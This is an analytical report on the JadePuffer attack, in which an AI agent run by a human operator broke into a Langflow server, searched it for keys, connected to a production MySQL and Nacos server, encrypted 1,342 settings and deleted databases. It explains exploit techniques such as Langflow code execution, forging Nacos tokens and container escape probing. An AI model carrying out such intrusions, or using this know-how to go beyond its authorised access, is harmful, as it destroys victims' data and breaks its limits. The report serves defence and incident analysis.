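# The JadePuffer ransomware attack, stage by stage

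## What Sysdig reported, and what it could see

Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave the name JadePuffer to the unknown operator behind a ransomware attack in late June 2026. An AI agent carried out the technical steps. It entered an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications and agents on language models, and searched that machine for passwords and keys. It then connected to a separate production server, took over the configuration service there, encrypted 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom demand. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's account of the attack, was published on 1 July and called it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware".

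Ordinary ransomware encrypts the victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the attacker offers to sell that key. ENCFORGE, a program that Sysdig linked to the same operator in July, works this way. Clark (2026) explains in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that it encrypts files with a fresh key on each run, then locks that key with a public key built into the program, so that only the matching private key can unlock it. Many criminal groups also copy the data out first (exfiltration) and threaten to publish it if the victim does not pay. The June attack fits neither pattern well. The agent's code displayed the key once and never stored or sent it, and Sysdig found no evidence that the agent had copied the databases out before deleting them.

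An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. If a login fails, the model can read the error message and write different code, whereas a fixed script would stop or try the same thing again.

Sysdig calls an attacker who works through such software an "agentic threat actor". Clark defines this as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent rather than from a set of tools that a person drives. Three weeks later, Clark's colleague Morin (2026) tightened the definition in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* to require that the agent read output, decide and act continuously, with no human making the decision at each step. This excludes someone who uses attack tools that an AI wrote, or who prompts a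 model while moving through a network. Morin's practical test is timing, because a person making those decisions leaves gaps in the record while thinking. An absence of gaps is fair evidence that nobody directed the attack from one step to the next, but it doesn't show what the operator had decided beforehand. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim.

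The term refers to the operator, and so does the name JadePuffer, though many retellings got this wrong. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, a post for the security company Expel, Scholes (2026) quotes the analyst Aaron Walton, who complained that second-hand reports were attaching the name to the software and losing sight of the person who directed it. Sysdig's own wording makes the two easy to confuse. For example, Morin writes that JadePuffer met a failed login and then credits the agent with the repair.

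### Two separate servers

The attacker got in through the first server, whose copy of Langflow had a flaw that let anyone on the internet run code on the machine without logging in. The flaw had been public for more than a year. The target was a different machine, also exposed to the internet, which ran the database program MySQL and Nacos, a service developed by Alibaba. Nacos stores the settings of an organisation's programs and tells those programs where to find one another, so losing its data may stop the organisation's software from running.

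Throughout the attack, the agent sent its payloads (the code to be run) to the first server as Python programs encoded as text in Base64. Some of these programs acted on that server. Others used it as a relay, connecting from there to the MySQL service on the database server and issuing commands over that connection.

The agent logged in to the database server with the password for root, the account with full administrative rights. Clark writes that Sysdig did not see the agent collect that password and that its origin is unknown. CyberScoop's article takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. The published evidence does not show that anything found on the first server led the agent to the second. Clark calls the two machines "distinct targets" and does not state outright that one organisation owned both.

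### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late June | The agent attacks the database server by way of the first server |
| 1 July | Sysdig publishes its first report |
| 6 July | CyberScoop publishes Clark's clarifications, including the human's part |
| First half of July | JadePuffer returns to the first server |
| 20 July | Sysdig publishes its second report, on ENCFORGE |

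Two of these dates are less certain than they look. The late-June date comes from CyberScoop. Sysdig's first report gives clock times to the second for part of the attack but no calendar date. Clark also mentions in passing that one of the agent's habits "recurred across sessions weeks apart". If those sessions belong to the same operator, as the context suggests, then the destructive session took place in late June and the intrusion began earlier.

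The date of JadePuffer's return in July is also unclear. Clark writes in the second report that JadePuffer came back "following the publication of our initial research on July 3", but dates that research to 1 July a few lines earlier. SC Media's *1st ‘agentic ransomware’ JADEPUFFER invades database at machine speed* supports the earlier date, since it refers to a blog post on "Wednesday", and 1 July was a Wednesday. So 3 July is either a mistake or the day of the return. Sysdig dated its detection rule for ENCFORGE 15 July, so it must have had the program by then.

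### What Sysdig captured

Sysdig's evidence comes from the first server. Sysdig has the payloads that the agent sent there, more than 600 by Clark's count, and at least some of the responses, since Clark reports which logins worked and quotes an error message that the agent received. This is direct evidence of what the agent tried and, in some cases, of the result.

Sysdig could read the commands the agent sent to the database server because they passed through the first server. But Clark does not disclose any access to the database server itself, whether through a copy of its disk, its logs, or a later check of which databases were gone. For example, Clark states as fact that 1,342 settings were encrypted. That may well be right, but in the published payloads the figure appears only in a ransom note the agent wrote.

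Some of the account is reconstruction, and Clark usually marks it as such. For example, Sysdig recorded a failed login to an administrator account that the agent had just created, and the repair that followed. Its explanation of the failure is conditional: the stored password would have been blank if a certain software component was unreachable. Sysdig also inferred that the attacker was a language model, based on the commentary in the code, the speed and precision of the corrections, and the agent's response to text it found along the way.

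The agent commented its code heavily, and these comments need the most caution. In one, the agent claimed to have backed up the databases to another server before deleting them. Clark describes this as the agent's own claim and found nothing to confirm it. Comments record what the model generated, but they are poor evidence of what happened on another machine. Press accounts also introduced small errors. For example, SC Media describes the agent as "mass deleting unencrypted files", but the captured commands delete databases.

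Sysdig could see nothing on the operator's side. Clark writes of having "no visibility into JADEPUFFER's system prompt or agent configuration". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model. This one might have contained the database server's address and password and a step-by-step plan, or little more than a goal. The payloads are consistent with either, and much of the later argument over how autonomous the attack was comes from this gap.

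Outsiders also cannot compare the account with the damaged machine, because Sysdig has not named the victim. The early coverage by SC Media, CyberScoop and Expel relies on Sysdig's report and on what Clark told reporters, so it adds clarifications and opinions but no independent evidence. Sysdig also sells the kind of monitoring its reports recommend, which is a reason to treat its larger claims with care. One of these is that the attack was the first of its kind, which Clark words as an assessment. The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a 26 August episode with Clark and Morin as guests, use the weaker phrase "one of the first documented cases". The technical findings are better supported, because Clark published enough of the decoded payloads for other specialists to judge them.

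### Whether the first server was a decoy

A honeypot is a decoy server that researchers expose to record what attackers do to it. The security company Sekoia, for instance, ran one with Flowise, a tool similar to Langflow, and watched an attacker steal the server's credentials and try to misuse its AI agent. Sysdig does not say in either of its JadePuffer reports that the first server was a honeypot, but several details in them suggest that it was.

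The most telling detail is that both reports describe some of the text on the target as "planted". One of Clark's reasons for thinking that a language model ran the attack is that it read this text and then did something that made sense only if it had understood it. Companies do not normally leave messages on working servers for an intruder's AI to find, but Sysdig had described the same technique a month earlier. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports a different attack, in which an error message from the server contained a planted marker that pointed to another address. The intruder's agent sent a request to that address. Clark argues that a human would have skipped over the marker.

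Clark's first report also describes the agent saving a file of stolen credentials "inside the jail", where it was "logged as a captured artifact". In computing, a jail is an enclosure that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. This wording sounds like it refers to a recording system, and it is an odd way to describe a company's working server.

The attacker also returned in July to what Clark calls "the same Langflow instance", through the same flaw. An owner who had just learned of a break-in would ordinarily have installed the update that fixes the flaw, but a researcher would have had good reason to leave it open.

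Sysdig does run decoys of this type. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that in March, within hours of the announcement of a new flaw, the company set up vulnerable Langflow servers across several cloud providers and logged attacks from six addresses in two days. Sysdig was still watching Langflow in June, and its *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (2026) reports live attacks on another flaw on 25 June, at about the time of JadePuffer's attack. However, JadePuffer used a different flaw from the ones in these posts, and neither post links those servers to this case.

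The server was probably a decoy, which would explain the planted text, the jail and the unrepaired flaw all at once, but this is an inference that Sysdig has not confirmed. Each clue could have another explanation. Sysdig's customers run its monitoring software, so a customer's server might have yielded an equally detailed record. "Jail" might be a loose term for an ordinary container, the sealed-off unit in which many companies run their programs. Sysdig used the word "honeypot" freely in March but not in the JadePuffer reports. That omission is only weak evidence against a decoy, because the June post about the planted marker doesn't use the word either. The notes to the Microsoft podcast also don't mention a decoy.

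If the inference is right, the secrets that the agent gathered on the first server may have been bait, with keys that opened nothing stored in folders with tempting names. The search would still show what the agent looked for and how it reacted to what it found, but not what anyone lost. CyberScoop, which describes the agent as finding AI companies' keys while it gathered information on "the victim's systems", would have treated two owners' systems as one victim's. Separate owners would also fit with the agent having obtained the root password from somewhere else.

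The commands to encrypt and delete went to the database server, so the damage there does not depend on who owned the relay. Clark describes the database server as a production machine and withholds parts of its database names, some of which refer to customers and users. If the relay was a Sysdig decoy, the episode would, if anything, be more awkward for the company, because the commands would have reached a stranger's database through a server it controlled. Clark does not say in either report whether Sysdig was watching at the time, or whether anyone warned the database's owner.

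## Entry through Langflow and the search for secrets

Langflow users build applications by connecting components in a visual workspace. Each component runs on Python code, which users can edit and execute on the server. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Langflow runs the code without a sandbox, which would limit what the code can reach, so anyone who can log in can do more or less what they like on the machine. The login keeps everyone else from doing the same. Sunkavally therefore doubted four flaws that others had reported earlier, because exploiting them seemed to require that the attacker could already log in or that the owner had switched the login off.

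The flaw that JadePuffer used, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-3248, was different because it worked even on servers with the login switched on. Langflow has a function that checks whether submitted code is valid, and this function accepted requests from anyone who could reach the server. Sunkavally, working for the security company Horizon3.ai, noticed the flaw within a few minutes of opening the source code.

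Working out how to exploit it took longer, because the function parsed the submitted code and acted only on the import statements, which load other modules, and the function definitions. It tried to load each imported module, which was no use to an attacker who could not first place a file on the server. It also had Python execute each function definition. This is normally harmless, because executing a definition only makes the function available for later use. The instructions inside it do not run until something calls the function.

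Sunkavally found a way to run commands on the server using a Python feature called a decorator, a line above a function that changes how the function behaves, for example by requiring a login before it runs. Python evaluates the decorator when it defines the function, and the decorator can contain any expression. An attacker could therefore put commands in the decorator of an empty function and submit it for checking, and the server would run them during the check. Another researcher soon published a second method, which put the commands in the default values of a function's inputs. Python also evaluates these when it defines the function.

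Sunkavally showed that an attacker could see the output of the commands by having them cause an error with the output in its message, which Langflow then sent back. In one demonstration, a single request returned the server's environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. These included the user name and password of Langflow's main administrator.

An AI agent depends on such replies. Clark's second report describes July payloads that used Langflow's error messages in this way. The first report does not describe how results came back in June, but they must have come back somehow, since later payloads responded to the outcome of earlier ones.

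An attacker can break in this way with one request and no AI, so the break-in is not evidence of the agent's skill. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and includes a US government assessment that attackers can exploit it automatically.

### How long a fix had existed

Sunkavally's timeline and NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, together give the history.

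| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Horizon3.ai reports the flaw to Langflow |
| 5 March 2025 | Langflow's developers add a repair to the source code |
| 31 March 2025 | Langflow releases version 1.3.0, which contains the repair |
| 7 April 2025 | The official record of the flaw becomes public |
| 9 April 2025 | A third party publishes a working exploit, and Horizon3.ai publishes its analysis |
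| 5 May 2025 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit |
| 26 May 2025 | CISA's deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product |

When the agent attacked the database server in late June 2026, the fix had been available for almost fifteen months and CISA's warning for nearly fourteen. Clark's remark about separate sessions suggests that the agent may have first entered some weeks earlier, which would shorten both periods by the same amount. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that nobody had applied the patch.

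Version 1.3.0 put the code check behind the login, so installing it would have closed the route that JadePuffer took, but it would not be enough today. The security company Resecurity describes a later flaw in the same code check, CVE-2026-0770, which affects versions up to 1.7.3 and again lets outsiders run code without logging in. The March 2026 flaw for which Sysdig set up decoys was in the feature for building public workflows, and attackers were using it within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). Because Langflow's purpose is to run users' code, any gap in the login tends to be this serious. An owner needs a current release and should also keep the server off the open internet. Sunkavally suggests an isolated network or the organisation's single sign-on system, so that an outsider would have to pass a separate check before reaching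 Langflow.

### Why these servers attract attackers

An application built in Langflow usually sends requests to a commercial language model, so the server needs a key that the model's provider uses to identify and bill the customer. The server often also holds credentials for cloud services, databases and file stores. Clark adds that teams tend to set these servers up quickly and without network controls. When Sunkavally wrote in April 2025, the search service Censys listed more than 500 Langflow servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

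A thief can use an AI provider's key to run models at the owner's expense, or sell it to someone who will. Like JadePuffer, an operation called KeyHunter, which Sysdig identified in May 2026, looked for such keys on Langflow servers. Clark's *NATS-as-C2* describes how the attacker broke in through Langflow and then collected cloud credentials and AI keys.

Cloud credentials can do more damage. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), a post for Microsoft, links JadePuffer to an attack inside Microsoft's Azure cloud that began with two compromised service principals, which are accounts for programs rather than people. The attack lasted about 18 hours in early June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The intruder used one account for almost 16 hours to list what the organisation had, then used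 the other to make more than 150 attempts in 35 minutes to delete resources or collect further credentials. These attempts deleted most of the storage accounts targeted. The Hacker News reports no link between the service principals and the first server, so the Azure attack only illustrates what such an operator can do with a stolen cloud credential.

### The search of the machine

Clark lists the agent's actions on the first server in order but does not say when each one happened. This stage may have taken minutes, or much longer if it spanned several sessions.

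The agent first looked up the user account it was running under, the operating system, and the machine's name, network connections and running programs. Human intruders and simple scripts do the same, because this information shows what the account is allowed to do and what other software they can reach.

It then searched the environment variables for secrets. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the source code, but any code that runs inside Langflow can read the variables that Langflow received. The agent looked for several kinds of secret in parallel:

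- keys for AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini
- credentials for the Chinese cloud providers Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and for Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- cryptocurrency wallets and seed phrases, the lists of words from which an owner can restore a wallet
- database credentials and configuration files

This is a list of what the agent looked for. Clark does not say which of these secrets were present in the environment, or that the agent found any working AI keys or cryptocurrency there. Some of the coverage blurs this difference. SC Media, for example, says JadePuffer "harvests" these secrets from the server. The list is also weak evidence of which model the agent itself used, because it names AI providers whose keys were worth stealing, though readers have looked there for a clue.

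SC Media also describes the search as "specifically targeting Chinese providers". Clark writes that the search explicitly covered them, and adds the three American providers in the same sentence. The Chinese names stand out, and they fit with a final target that ran Alibaba's Nacos. But they could equally come from an operator's instructions or from a model listing as many large providers as it could. Clark draws no conclusion from them about where the operator is.

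The remedy for this weakness is to keep valuable keys out of the environment of any internet-facing program. Clark recommends a secrets manager, a separate service that stores credentials and releases each one only to the programs that need it. An intruder who controls Langflow might still be able to request the keys Langflow uses, but would no longer find all the credentials in one place.

### Langflow's own database

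The evidence of theft is stronger for the agent's next step. On this server, Langflow kept its records in a Postgres database. The agent copied the contents, including stored credentials, API keys (which programs use to identify themselves to a service) and user records. It wrote the output to files on the server, read them and deleted them. Clark's second report again states that the agent harvested credentials from this database.

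Clark does not say how many credentials there were or which services they were for. If the server was a decoy, the credentials may not have given access to anything. Clark also does not explain why the files were deleted. Deleting them removed traces that an owner might have found on the disk, but it did not hide the payloads from Sysdig, which had already recorded them.

Langflow has to be able to read its own database, so anyone who controls Langflow can read it too, and no database setting fully prevents that. An owner can limit what an attacker can do with the stored credentials by giving each one access to a single task and replacing it regularly. Shane Barney, chief information security officer at Keeper Security, makes a similar recommendation in comments reported by The Decoder. After a break-in, the owner has to treat every credential in the database as stolen and replace it.

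### The scan of the internal network

The agent next looked for other machines and services it could reach from the first server. Organisations often protect internal services less well than public ones because they assume outsiders cannot connect to them. That assumption fails once an attacker can run code on a machine inside the network.

The agent scanned the internal address range and also tried services by name. It probed databases, file stores, services that hold secrets, and directories that programs use to find one another. It tried default credentials on these, the user names and passwords that makers preset and publish in their manuals.

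Clark names one service that answered, a MinIO file store, and reports no successful login to any other during this scan. The breadth of the scan is therefore weak evidence of how much of a network the agent entered. If firewall rules had let the Langflow server contact only the few services it needs, the agent would have found little.

### The MinIO file store

MinIO is file-storage software that an organisation runs on its own machines. It copies the interface of S3, Amazon's storage service, so software written for one generally works with the other. It keeps files in containers called buckets. Companies use MinIO to store application data, backups and machine learning models, though Clark says it rarely features in attacks.

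The agent tried two addresses where MinIO commonly runs, an internal name and the server's own local address. The published payloads use the local address, so the store appears to have been running on the first server. The agent first sent a health check, which only tests whether the service is running and needs no login, and then requested administrative information. It then logged in with MinIO's default user name and password and requested a list of all the buckets.

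The agent had asked for the reply to this request in JSON, but the store answered in XML. Both are text formats for structured data, and code written to read one usually fails on the other. The next payload repeated the request, read the answer as XML using the labels that S3 puts on the items in its lists, and printed the name and creation date of each bucket.

A fixed script could have handled the reply only if its author had written code for both formats. The correction came in a new payload sent after the reply, and it matched the reply's contents. This is good evidence that something read the reply before writing the next payload. It is weaker evidence that no person was involved, because a programmer would have recognised XML immediately and Clark publishes no timings for this exchange. The fix was also easy for a language model, since public documentation covers the S3 format in detail.

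The list included buckets for application data, backups and machine learning files, and one for the state files of Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from written descriptions. State files record what Terraform has built, sometimes with passwords included. The agent listed the files in every bucket but gave priority to the Terraform bucket and to another that held internal configuration. From the configuration bucket it fetched two files by name, credentials.json and an .env file, the usual name for a file of environment variables.

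Both names are so conventional that a fixed script could have requested them without reading any list. The choice of bucket is slightly more telling, because the agent had to pick it from the names the store returned. Clark does not mention the agent downloading the backups or the machine learning files, or opening any Terraform state file. At this stage, the agent seems to have been seeking access to other systems more than the data itself.

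The clearest theft on the first server was of the credentials file, which contained a service's settings, including an access key and the matching secret. The payload saved a copy on the server and printed the beginning of the text. Clark reports that the full key pair appeared on the attacker's terminal, but doesn't report what the .env file contained.

This qualifies Clark's statement in the second report that Sysdig found no evidence of exfiltration in the first campaign. The agent was sending its payloads from outside the server, so a key that appeared on its terminal had already left the server. Clark presumably means that nobody saw the agent copy out data in bulk. Displaying data is very different from copying it in bulk when the target is a customer database, but a key pair is only a few dozen characters long, so an attacker who can see it has a copy.

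It is unknown whether the key pair was useful. Clark concludes that the agent "harvested and reused credentials", but the first report describes no case in which a credential from the first server gave access to anything else. The agent got into MinIO with a default password, and Sysdig did not see where the database server's root password came from.

Changing the factory password would have stopped the agent at the list of buckets. Keeping credentials out of a general file store would have limited the loss even if the agent had got in. Barney told SC Media that every entry point JadePuffer exploited "traces back to a failure of credential governance". That describes MinIO well but not Langflow, where a software defect, the missing login check, let the agent in without a credential.

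### The recurring contact task

The last step Clark lists on the first server was installing a scheduled task. The agent used cron, Linux's built-in scheduler, to contact one of the attacker's servers every 30 minutes. Clark lists that server's address as the source of the break-in.

Security researchers call such a signal a beacon. Clark classes this one as persistence, meaning a way for an attacker to keep access to a machine after the first session ends, and SC Media repeats the term. The published command does less than that term suggests, because it only requests a page from the attacker's server, waits up to five seconds for an answer and ignores any reply. It would have shown the operator that the machine was still running and could still make outside connections, but it could not have received new instructions unless someone changed it. Clark does not report whether any of the signals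 arrived.

The operator didn't need the task to get back in, because the original flaw was still open in July. Deleting the task without updating Langflow would not have made the owner any safer.

Clark advises defenders to watch for scheduled tasks that make outside connections, and to restrict which outside addresses an application server can contact. A strict restriction would have blocked the beacon. It would have had a greater effect on the next stage, because the agent also sent its commands to the database server through the first server.

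## The takeover of the production database server

From the first server, the agent logged in as root to the internet-facing MySQL service on the database server. This let it read, change or delete anything in the databases, but did not give it control of the machine they ran on. With that access, the agent could have done all the later damage without taking over Nacos.

### Where the root password came from

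Clark says the origin of the root password is unknown, although Sysdig was well placed to trace it. The payloads contained the password, which Clark's published code replaces with a placeholder, so Sysdig could have searched for it among the secrets on the first server. If that server was a Sysdig decoy, the company would have planted those secrets itself and known that the password was not among them.

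Later accounts are more definite. CyberScoop reports, in the reporter's own words, that a person got the password through an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints the opening of a TechCrunch story, attributes this to Clark and adds that someone handed the credentials to the operation. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark clarified that a human had found the credentials.

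Clark may well have told reporters all of this, but none of these articles quotes Clark on how Sysdig knows it, and the company's second report does not return to the subject. Most likely, someone gave the agent the root password, since it apparently didn't obtain it in any session that Sysdig captured. The most obvious source is an earlier break-in. The operator could also have bought the password, or guessed it, since anyone on the internet could try passwords on the open port. Clark reports no run of failed root logins, so any guessing probably happened earlier or from another machine.

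Some accounts still say that the agent found the password on the Langflow server. Hive Pro's *JADEPUFFER: Ransomware Just Went Fully Autonomous*, a security company's summary, states that "harvested credentials enabled a pivot" to the database server. Clark's remark about reused credentials makes this an easy mistake, but SC Media and The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) avoid it. Removing every secret from the Langflow server would have been sensible, but as far as anyone has shown, it would not have protected the database.

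### Whether this was lateral movement

"Lateral movement" is an intruder's progress from one compromised machine to others. Typically, the intruder breaks into a public server and uses its place inside the organisation's network to reach machines that outsiders cannot. Much of the press coverage describes JadePuffer this way. The Next Web reports that the agent moved "deeper into the network", and HSToday reports that it moved through the target's network. Riley (2026), in *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*, also writes that it "pushed deeper into the network", but later calls the target "a second internet-facing server". Anyone can reach such a server from the internet, so it is not deep inside a network in any useful sense.

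Clark uses the term "lateral movement" in both Sysdig reports, and in the second calls the database server "downstream" of Langflow. But in the first report, Clark describes that server as internet-exposed and says the agent connected to its exposed MySQL port. Clark also advises owners there to restrict outgoing connections so that a compromised machine cannot reach "external databases". The agent scanned the first server's internal network, but Clark doesn't say the scan found the database server. The published code hides the database server's address, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent used a public or internal address.

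On this evidence, the agent could have made the same connection from almost any computer. The first server gave it somewhere to run its code, and the database's logs would have shown that server's address instead of the operator's. "Relay" describes this role better than "lateral movement". The main exception would be if a firewall admitted the first server but blocked unknown addresses, because the operator would then have needed the Langflow break-in. Clark mentions no such firewall and recommends that owners restrict which addresses can connect, which suggests that this owner had not.

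Closing the MySQL port to the internet, or accepting connections only from a few known addresses, would have kept the agent out even though it had the right password. The usual defence against lateral movement, dividing an internal network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, would probably have done little here.

### What Nacos controls

Large applications often consist of many small programs, called microservices, whose addresses change as machines start and stop. Each program registers its address with Nacos when it starts so that the others can find it. According to its documentation, Nacos also checks whether each program is healthy so that requests don't go to failed ones.

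A developer can also change a setting in Nacos, and the programs that use it pick up the new value without being reinstalled. An intruder could therefore change the behavior of many programs from a single control panel. They could read the settings, which often include passwords for other systems, or point a program at a machine they control. Clark reports neither of these in this attack, where the agent went on to encrypt the settings.

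*Authentication*, a page of the Nacos manual, calls the software's login "a weak authentication system to prevent business misuse", so the developers do not present it as a barrier to attackers. The page also says that Nacos must run in a trusted internal network, never on the public internet. The login is off by default. The owner of the database server evidently did not follow the advice about the network, since Clark describes the whole server as exposed.

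### The three ways the agent tried to get in

Nacos kept its settings and user accounts in a MySQL database on this server. The agent already controlled that database, but it also tried to get past Nacos's own login. Clark says it used several methods at the same time.

| Method | What it depended on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the login (CVE-2021-29441) | An old version of Nacos, or an unsafe setting in a newer one | Not stated |
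| Forging an access token | A server that still used the published default key | Failed |
| Adding an administrator to the database | Root access to MySQL | Worked on the second attempt |

The login bypass exploited the way Nacos servers recognise one another. An organisation may run several copies of Nacos together, and these need to exchange requests without logging in. Versions 1.2 to 1.4.0 identified requests from other Nacos servers by their User-Agent, a label in which the sending software identifies itself. Because the sender writes that label, an outsider could claim to be a Nacos server and skip the login. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-29441* (2021), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, rates this 9.8 out of 10 for severity and warns that any user might carry out any administrative task. Version 1.4.1 replaced this check with one that uses an identifying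 name and value the owner can set. Owners could still switch the old check back on while upgrading.

Clark lists this flaw among those the agent tried to exploit but doesn't say whether the attempt worked. SC Media says it helped the agent take over the server, and HSToday says a known flaw gave the agent administrator access. A database called "nacos-2.3.2" on the agent's later list of databases to delete suggests that the flaw was no longer there. If the name refers to the version of Nacos in use, the software was well past 1.4.1. However, the settings the agent encrypted were in another database, called just "nacos", so the numbered one could have belonged to a separate installation or been left over from an upgrade.

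The agent's second method was to forge an access token. When a user logs in, Nacos issues a token, a piece of text that the user's software sends with each later request in place of the password. The token contains the username, an expiry time (five hours later by default) and a signature that Nacos computes using a secret key. Nacos accepts the token if the signature is correct, so anyone who knows the key can create a valid token for any user without a password.

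For years, Nacos came with a default key printed in its public manual, and many owners never changed it. The developers removed the default in early 2.2 releases. Alibaba Cloud reports that many installations then failed to start because their owners had relied on the default. Version 2.2.2 let Nacos start without a key if the login was off, but owners who turned it on still had to choose their own key.

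The forged token failed on this server, and the agent gave up on the method. Clark quotes the response, "custom secret in use", but doesn't say whether it came from Nacos or the agent's own test code. Either way, it shows that the default key did not work, so the owner had apparently set a different one. Clark's conclusions nevertheless list "an unchanged default signing key" among the old weaknesses that the attack relied on. This contradicts the captured response, which is better evidence because it concerns this particular server. The Next Web repeated the error, writing that the agent seized the system with the help of a default key "that no one had ever changed".

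In the method that worked, the agent used its root access to Nacos's database to add a new administrator to the tables of users and roles. The users table stores a hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. Nacos checks the password submitted at login against this hash, so the agent had to choose a password, compute its hash in the format Nacos expected, and store it with the new account. Updating Nacos or changing its key would not have prevented this, because the method did not exploit a flaw in Nacos, and anyone with root access to the database can edit the list of users directly.

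### The 31-second correction

The agent's first attempt to add an administrator failed. Clark gives the times of the attempt and the repair, in UTC:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The agent inserts the new administrator account | – |
| 19:34:36 | It tries to log in to Nacos with the account and fails | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | It tries Nacos's default login and computes a hash for a simpler password | 12 |
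| 19:35:07 | It deletes the account and creates it again with a new hash | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | It logs in successfully | 11 |

The widely quoted figure of 31 seconds is the time from the failed login at 19:34:36 to the corrected account at 19:35:07. The agent confirmed that the correction worked with a successful login 11 seconds later, 42 seconds after the failed login and 54 seconds after the first insertion.

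Clark attributes the failure to the way the first payload computed the hash. The payload, a Python program, started a second Python process to do the calculation and read the text it printed. The calculation needed a software library called bcrypt. If the second process couldn't find the library, it would have printed no hash, and the payload, which did not check for this, would have stored a blank instead. No password would then have worked. The corrected payload loaded bcrypt directly and printed the library's version number to confirm that it was available. If the library had been missing, the corrected payload would have stopped with an error before storing anything.

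This explanation fits the sequence well, but Clark words it as a conditional and doesn't report that the stored hash was blank. The corrected code gives it some support, because a comment there refers to creating the user with a "proper hash". The model evidently treated the hash as the problem, but that diagnosis may have been wrong.

The success of the second attempt doesn't settle the matter either, because the agent changed both the method of computing the hash and the password itself, which it replaced with a simpler one. The original password contained symbols, which can cause trouble if a program doesn't encode them properly in a web request. If the agent's login code had that fault, the simpler password would have worked even if the first hash had been sound. Clark does not publish the login code, so outsiders can't rule this out.

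A delay inside Nacos is another possible but less likely cause. According to another page of the Nacos documentation, the service can keep a temporary copy of its users and their permissions, so changes may not take effect for about 15 seconds. The agent's first login attempt failed 12 seconds after it inserted the account, but its successful login came only 11 seconds after the second insertion. If Nacos refreshed its copy every 15 seconds, a refresh would have had to fall in the second interval but not the first, which requires the timing to line up to within about two seconds.

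Clark told CyberScoop that the agent "read the error" and switched from one way of computing the hash to the other. But the published timeline records only that Nacos returned no token at the failed login, from which the agent could tell that the login had failed but not why. The agent seems to have narrowed down the cause with its next payload. Clark describes this payload as checking two possible causes in parallel, but doesn't say what they were or publish the results of either check. Trying the default login might have shown whether the login request itself worked, and could also have provided another way in. Computing a new hash might have shown that the calculation was returning nothing.

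The episode, like the exchange with the MinIO store, is still good evidence that the agent used the result of one step to choose the next. It is weaker evidence that the agent understood exactly what was wrong, because someone unsure of the cause might also change several things at once and see whether the login works. Clark separately argues that the speed is a sign that no person was directing the steps.

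The new account seems to have made little difference to the rest of the attack. Clark describes no use of it after the successful login, and the code that encrypted the settings connected to MySQL as root. A Nacos administrator account could have been useful to the attacker later, for instance if the owner had changed the root password but not checked the list of Nacos users, so it makes sense to do both after a similar attack.

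### The attempt to get out of the database

The agent had root access only to MySQL. To control the rest of the machine, it would have needed a way to run commands on the operating system. According to Clark, it spent about eight minutes looking for one before it began the encryption.

MySQL can read and write some files on the machine where it runs, depending on how the owner has configured it. The agent tested this by writing a small text file and reading it back. It then used this ability to check whether MySQL was running in a container and to look for weaknesses in the container's separation from the machine hosting it. It tried to read system files that describe a program's environment, including one that lists the disks and folders available to the program. It also checked which disk locations it had permission to use.

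One of the checks looked for the Docker socket, the channel through which other software sends commands to Docker, a widely used program for running containers. Clark's second report explains that a program that can write to the socket can make Docker start a new container with the host's entire disk attached, and can then read or change anything on that disk. Owners sometimes make the socket available inside a container for convenience. Finding it would not have been enough here, because MySQL's file-reading function cannot send commands to Docker. The agent would still have needed a way to run a program inside MySQL's container.

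The agent also checked MySQL's list of added functions, which might have led to a way to run commands on the operating system. MySQL lets administrators add functions written as compiled code, which run as part of the database program, so an attacker who can install one can use it to run such commands. Clark does not report what the agent found in the list or that it installed a function.

Clark reports no successful breakout. The later commands in the first report, which encrypted and deleted data, all went through the MySQL connection, as one would expect if the agent had not broken out. But Clark publishes the checks without their results, so it is unclear how close the agent came to breaking out, or whether MySQL was running in a container.

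After the checks, the agent ran a cleanup step whose code printed "Cleaned". The step deleted a database table, but the test had created a file, which the published commands would have left in place. The agent then wrote another small file to mark the cleanup as finished. Both files would have stayed on the database server, where an investigator could have found them, unless a payload that Clark did not publish removed them.

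## Encryption and deletion of the data

The agent encrypted the Nacos settings with one short payload. The code, which Clark published, had five steps:

1. It generated a random key and printed it.
2. It had MySQL create a new table with the name of every setting and an encrypted copy of its contents.
3. It deleted the original table of settings.
4. It deleted the table in which Nacos keeps earlier versions of the settings.
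5. It created a table containing the ransom note.

Two minutes later, another payload inserted the note again, this time citing 1,342 settings. The agent probably counted rows to get this number, though Clark doesn't publish a command that does so.

The published code has no error handling, so if MySQL had failed to create the encrypted copy, the program should have stopped before deleting anything. Therefore, if the originals are gone, the encrypted copy probably exists.

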